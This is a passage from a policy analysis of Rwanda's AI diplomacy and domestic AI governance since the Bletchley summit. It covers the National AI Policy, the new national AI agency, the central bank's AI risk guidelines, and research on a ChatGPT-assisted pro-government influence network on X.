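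Few African governments could run such a laboratory now. Segun and colleagues cite an index of 41 African countries, only 11 of which showed any evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data stop in November 2023, so they don't cover what governments did after Bletchley. The shortage of equipment is probably harder to fix. Automated tests of frontier models need a great deal of computing power, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

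The two camps of researchers overlap. Chinasa Okolo co-wrote the papers led by Ireri and Wiaterek, but also criticised the hype at the Kigali summit in *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025). The article objected to a speaker's claim that artificial general intelligence would arrive by the end of 2025, and to a sponsor's report that presented AI as the only way to transform critical sectors. It played down how close AI was to general intelligence, and models have improved a great deal since. But a person can doubt such timelines and still want governments to prepare for severe harm.

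Iluobe and Selvan class Rwanda as a "Strategic Balancer", meaning that it combines strong development ambitions with substantive attention to governance. They give Nigeria and Ghana the same label. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with national strategies. Across all the countries, officials concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to increasingly capable frontier systems. The labels rest on the researchers' reading of a small set of public statements, so they measure emphasis rather than action. Rwanda's label matches Kagame's speeches fairly well.

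### From catastrophic harm to voluntary measures

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to AI safety in each summit's main text and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count seems to include the word "safe" as well as "safety". The Seoul figure comes from the leaders' Declaration, which Rwanda did not endorse. The ministers' text, which Rwanda did accept, uses the two words more than 20 times. In the documents Rwanda accepted, references to safety therefore peaked at Seoul and then declined.

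The Paris statement contains none of the proposals on risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready. By New Delhi, governments no longer mentioned biological weapons, models that evade human oversight, or the special responsibility of frontier developers. They wrote only that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important.

In other respects the series moved towards Rwanda's priorities. The New Delhi endorsers called digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity prerequisites for using AI, very close to what Kagame had said in Kigali. They also devoted whole passages to skills, access to computing resources and economic growth, much more space than developing countries had received at Bletchley.

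Rwanda deserves little of the credit for this, because larger states had come to want what Rwanda wanted for their own reasons. India hosted the summit and chose its themes. The US vice-president had called at the Paris summit for more attention to AI's opportunities, and both Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes in 2025.

The best defence of the new agenda is that it gives poorer countries something to use. Singh and colleagues argue that bringing AI to more people is a legitimate aim for international cooperation and need not wait for governments to settle questions of safety. They also note that the working group on trusted AI proposed a shared collection of testing tools for the Global South. The declaration recognises what appears to be the same project, under the name Trusted AI Commons. Free tools could be more useful to a country without a testing laboratory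 than another warning about catastrophe, if somebody maintains them.

But critics of the focus on frontier risk lost ground as well. In the UK government text, the Bletchley governments named bias, privacy and human rights among the issues to address, but none of these words appears in the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration also leaves out linguistic diversity in testing, although thirteen AI companies promised in separate voluntary commitments to improve their testing in under-represented languages. Rachovitsa describes a similar loss in Britain, where the renamed AI Security Institute removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability from its public materials. "Security" in this sense covers attacks by malicious people and leaves out much of the harm that ordinary use can cause.

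### Who speaks for Africa

Rwanda's claim to represent the continent rests mainly on its ability to bring people together. Kagame chairs the board of Smart Africa, which has 40 member countries, and the Kigali summit produced the first continental declaration on AI. Okolo counted 49 of the African Union's 55 members among the signatories, but the published list includes 52 African states. When Kagame calls for investment in infrastructure and skills, he can point to a text that most African governments have accepted.

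The African Union has a better formal claim than Rwanda to speak for Africa on AI. Its Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and Rwanda has no known mandate from the Union on the subject. The strategy covers environmental damage, faults in AI systems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. It also goes further on safety than the Kigali signatories did. Segun and colleagues note that it calls for government rules to address "advanced and complex AI Systems" and proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security.

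However, Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance, which leaves room for others to lead. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, complained that African initiatives often begin from nothing, run out of money and collapse. It suggested building a permanent structure on existing bodies, such as the African Union's development agency or Smart Africa. Until such a structure exists, outsiders may treat whichever government turns up most often as Africa's representative.

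Other governments could make the same claim, and on safety Kenya and Morocco have a stronger case than Rwanda. Kenya has endorsed as many summit texts as Rwanda, helped to found the Paris platform and belongs to the testing network. At New Delhi it also announced a partnership with India and Italy to spread AI across Africa, according to its Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026). Iluobe and Selvan judge that Morocco has done more than any other African country to emphasise the risks of advanced AI.

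Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo also makes it harder for its government to present its views as the continent's. Okolo, who attended the Kigali summit, noticed that prominent funders were missing, especially European and North American development agencies, and linked this to the conflict. Few African Union staff came either, although the chairperson of its Commission did. This is one participant's impression, and funders may have had other reasons to stay away, such as tighter aid budgets.

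Several of these researchers want a shared African body to test AI models and study their risks, but they differ on who should run it. Orembo would run it through the African Union. Wiaterek and colleagues would have the Africa AI Council set up a task force, which would put the work under Smart Africa and closer to Kagame. People at the Kigali summit also discussed an African AI safety institute, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), but only the proposed scientific panel made it into the declaration. Rwanda therefore has no detailed African position on frontier safety to present, even if other governments were content to let it speak for them.

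## Whether Rwanda has acted on what it endorsed

Since Bletchley, Rwanda has done a good deal to spread AI at home but little to check whether AI systems are safe. This is hard to call a breach, because the summit texts let each government choose policies to suit its circumstances and set almost no deadlines. It is still fair to ask whether Rwanda has risk-based rules, officials who can assess AI, human oversight of important systems, and protection for people's rights and for public debate.

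### The National AI Policy

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy, the country's main document on AI, on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. That was six months before the Bletchley summit, so the policy cannot show that the government acted on the Declaration, though it does show that officials already shared some of the same concerns.

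*The National AI Policy* (2023), a summary published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, lists six priority areas. The ministry classes skills, computing infrastructure and data as "enablers", and adoption in the public and private sectors as "accelerators". The sixth area, ethical guidelines, is the only "safeguard". Rwanda's utilities regulator wrote the guidelines and is supposed to promote them, hold a yearly forum on how people use them, and revise them every three years. The ministry also planned to give government departments responsibility for AI ethics. The summary does not cover testing advanced models or keeping autonomous systems under human control.

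The policy helps explain Rwanda's diplomacy. Its last recommendation is to take part in global forums on AI, and one measure of success is the number of international platforms on which Rwanda is an official member and "actively provides thought-leadership". By that measure, Rwanda can make progress by joining and contributing to these platforms, even if nothing changes at home.

The policy's budget is usually reported as about $76.5 million over five years, though the ministry's summary gives no total. No account of what the government has spent has been found.

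The policy is best known for its emphasis on skills. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, said in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (2026) that skills make up roughly 70% of its substance. Carl Mabuka, who helps run a small software company, attributed the same figure to Ingabire in allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026). The ministry's list of activities suggests a lower share. Skills account for 21 of the 73 numbered activities (29%), and adding the training exercises in other areas would still leave the total below half. The 70% may refer to the budget or to the full text of the policy.

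### The National AI Agency

The Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. Ingabire explained in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that AI work was spread across several institutions, none of which had "a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale". iAfrica reported that the agency takes over the work of the ministry's AI office.

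The agency's mandate covers government services, research, skills, "ethics and safety", industry, commercialisation and international partnerships. Ingabire said it would address slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and a lack of investment. None of these is a safety problem, and she did not mention testing models. There is no public sign that the agency will do the work of a safety institute, although "ethics and safety" is broad enough to include testing and the Seoul ministers left room for "other relevant institutions" to do such work.

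Ingabire also said the agency would concentrate on putting AI to use and would not replace C4IR Rwanda, the technology-policy centre, which she described as a platform for policy innovation, regulatory experiments and governance. The centre's director, Crystal Rugege, is Rwanda's nominee to the International AI Safety Report, so the official best placed to follow research on frontier risk works outside the new agency.

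The agency is still being set up. On 27 October 2026, Kagame appointed chief officers for operations, for delivery, and for strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). The announcement named no chief executive, and none of the three posts is specifically for safety. Mabuka had complained in June that the agency had no budget, timeline or staff. The appointments partly address this, but there is still no known public budget.

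The new chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. The Gates Foundation pledged up to $7.5 million to the hub, Sugira (2025) reported in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*. By June 2026 the hub had secured about 25 billion Rwandan francs ($17 million) from all its partners, according to Njoya (2026) in *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation*. Its projects include forecasting demand for medical supplies, helping to diagnose problems in pregnancy and assessing schoolchildren's learning, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026).

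Supporters of the agency also expect it to deliver services more than scrutiny. *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (allAfrica, 2026), an editorial republished from The New Times, warned against duplicating existing work and called for clear mandates and adequate funding. It proposed judging the agency by whether farmers get better information, health care becomes more efficient, businesses compete better and young people find good jobs, but did not include safety among these tests.

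### Rules without an AI law

Rwanda has no AI law and no AI safety institute. Only general laws apply to AI, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The constitution guarantees equality and privacy. A 2021 law on personal data requires organisations that handle it to register with the National Cyber Security Authority and to get its authorisation before storing the data abroad. The storage rule matters for AI because many of the systems Rwandans use run on foreign servers. However, this law also predates the Bletchley summit.

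The government has planned more specific rules. In June 2024 a ministry technologist, Victor Muvunyi, said the National AI Policy was preparing the way for regulations, allAfrica reported. Around March 2025 another official said a revision of the 2016 ICT law would add transparency requirements and accountability mechanisms for AI, according to The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*. The revision does not appear to have passed. CIPIT still listed the 2016 law in July 2026, and in November 2026 Mugisha wrote that the policy's ethical principles had not become legal duties.

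The National Bank of Rwanda, the country's central bank, has gone further than the ministry. In June 2026 it issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions*. Boards must decide how much AI risk they will accept, and institutions must keep an inventory of their AI systems. Institutions must also assess the likely effects of a high-risk system before using it. Afterwards they must keep checking for drift, a gradual change in the data or in a model's performance that makes its results less reliable.

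This is the clearest example of risk-based AI policy in Rwanda since Bletchley. It also addresses one of the everyday harms that worry African critics of the summits, automated lending systems that wrongly refuse people credit. However, it covers only financial institutions, and no evidence has been found that the summits prompted it. No assessment of banks' compliance has been found either, which is unsurprising after six months.

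### Skills before rules

The government's argument for putting skills first is partly economic. According to Mugisha, Ingabire has said that Rwanda needs its own trained people both to sustain an AI industry and to manage the disruption. Mugisha extends the argument to regulation. One of the policy's five ethical principles is explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its result. A regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot tell whether a company has met that standard, so nobody could enforce a law passed too early.

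The government shows some sign of accepting this reasoning. Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI* reports that members of parliament have had training in AI, which Ingabire called an important first step towards effective governance. Legislators who understand AI are also more likely to write a sensible law.

Critics answer that the trained people have not arrived. When Mabuka needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, he could list only two people in Kigali able to do it, and neither had any time left that year. He added that a good engineer can earn about three times the local rate working remotely for a foreign company. He thinks an agency can coordinate these people but cannot produce them. Mabuka admits his company would benefit from a larger talent pool, but UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence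 (AI) and Innovation* (2026) also lists a "limited pool of advanced AI talent" among the country's main constraints.

Mugisha is more optimistic about the workforce, because he believes the skills-first approach has already produced capable people. He is more worried about the law and thinks binding rules should now follow. He notes that dealers in Rwanda already sell cars with self-driving hardware, although nobody has certified the self-driving features for local use, and the law does not clearly settle who would be liable if a driver switched them on. He wants an AI act that requires companies that build or use high-risk systems to assess their risks continuously, and an agency with the power to enforce it.

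Mabuka and UNDP probably have the better evidence on skills, but their point weakens the case for waiting. If engineers keep leaving, the government may never feel ready to regulate. The central bank's guidelines suggest that an institution with experienced supervisors can write rules for its own sector while the rest of the state is still learning. Testing frontier models, however, requires specialists that Rwanda lacks.

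### An influence network on X

The most serious doubt about Rwanda's endorsements concerns disinformation. At Bletchley, the government joined others in saying it was especially concerned that AI could amplify disinformation. In June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, researchers at Clemson University described a network of accounts on X that used AI to promote Kagame and attack his critics.

Wack, Linvill and Warren, of the university's Media Forensics Hub, which looks for coordinated influence campaigns, reported the findings in *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024). They began with the reaction to *Rwanda Classified*, a Forbidden Stories investigation which examined the suspicious death of the Rwandan reporter John Williams Ntwali. They found at least 464 accounts that had flooded the discussion with pro-government material. Wack wrote for allAfrica (2024) that the network had posted more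 than 650,000 messages since January 2024, but did not say how many of them AI had written.

Researchers had usually caught earlier networks because many accounts posted the same text. Here the operators used ChatGPT to word one idea in many ways, which made copying harder to spot. But they were careless. Most posts were a sentence or two followed by a hashtag, and accounts sometimes published identical messages almost at once. Some users also pasted in their instructions to ChatGPT or its reply, including an offer of 50 ideas for thanking the ruling party, according to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024).

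VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) reports that about 52% of the content concerned the conflict in Congo, 16% targeted Kagame's critics, and the rest praised his record. The accounts also promoted Kagame's candidacy before the election that July.

The researchers had strong evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence of who was in charge. Most messages went out during working hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggests that people posted them as part of their job, or at least while at work. Those people could have been civil servants, contractors or party supporters. VOA attributed the campaign to Kagame's government, but Africa Confidential wrote more cautiously of "actors aligned with the government". No published order, payment or contract linking the accounts to a state body has turned up.

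OpenAI later confirmed part of the findings. Its *Rwandan election content* (2024) says the company banned accounts that originated in Rwanda, and links the activity to "individuals in Rwanda" without naming the government. OpenAI started from Clemson's findings, but it could examine the ChatGPT accounts themselves, while the researchers had to work from posts on X.

OpenAI also found that the posts reached few people. None that it identified had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and many had none. But the operators may have wanted to bury other messages more than to persuade anyone. In *Rwanda Classified*, Hervada (2025) reports that the 464 accounts produced 44% of posts with the hashtag #RwandaClassified in the days after the investigation was published. A reader searching for the investigation would have had to get past those posts. Hervada also found the network active again in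 February 2025, when it posted mostly about Congo.

No government reply to the Clemson findings could be found. *Rwanda's Online Militants* (2025), from the Rwandan news outlet KT Press, offers a partial defence of pro-government accounts in general, presenting Kagame's online defenders as real citizens answering what it calls a coordinated campaign of genocide denial. Denial is a real problem, and some of the government's online supporters are surely sincere, but this does not explain the leaked ChatGPT instructions or the account whose profile picture Hervada found to be an altered photograph of an Algerian actress.

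### Kagame's warning and the treatment of critics

Ten months after the Clemson report, Kagame told the Kigali summit that it would be dangerous "if we involved artificial intelligence too much in our politics". He said some good might come of it, but "terrible things" might happen too. He was speaking about diplomacy and geopolitics as well as domestic politics, and his main point was that people should stay in charge of AI. He did not mention elections, propaganda or the network on X.

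The contrast is awkward for Kagame, but it would be hypocrisy only if he or his officials had approved the network, which nobody has shown. Even so, the government could easily have supported his warning by condemning the use of AI for fake political accounts or asking its data and communications regulators to investigate. There is no known record that it did either.

Human Rights Watch has accused the ruling party of answering criticism with surveillance and intimidation, and sometimes with killings and disappearances, at home and abroad. Forbidden Stories alleged that the authorities had used surveillance technology even against members of the ruling party. VOA described the reported use of Pegasus, a phone spyware program, and said the government denied the allegations.

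These allegations are mostly about spyware and physical threats, so they do not show that Rwanda has misused AI. They matter here because oversight of AI depends on people who can complain safely. If the allegations are true, a journalist who discovered that a government system was making unfair decisions, or a researcher with test results that would embarrass a ministry, would have reason to hesitate to speak out. The data protection law gives them limited reassurance because the National Cyber Security Authority, which enforces it, is part of the state.

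Rwanda also promotes its AI work abroad. The government has hired at least a dozen public relations and lobbying firms in the United States and Britain, according to Forbidden Stories' *In the West and online, Rwanda's influence machine keeps churning*. One American firm, Yorktown Solutions, distributed Sugira's article about the AI Scaling Hub on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board, and disclosed this to the US Justice Department. Many governments pay for such publicity, and the hub is a real, funded programme. But favourable coverage of Rwanda's AI plans is weak evidence of how the state uses or controls the technology.
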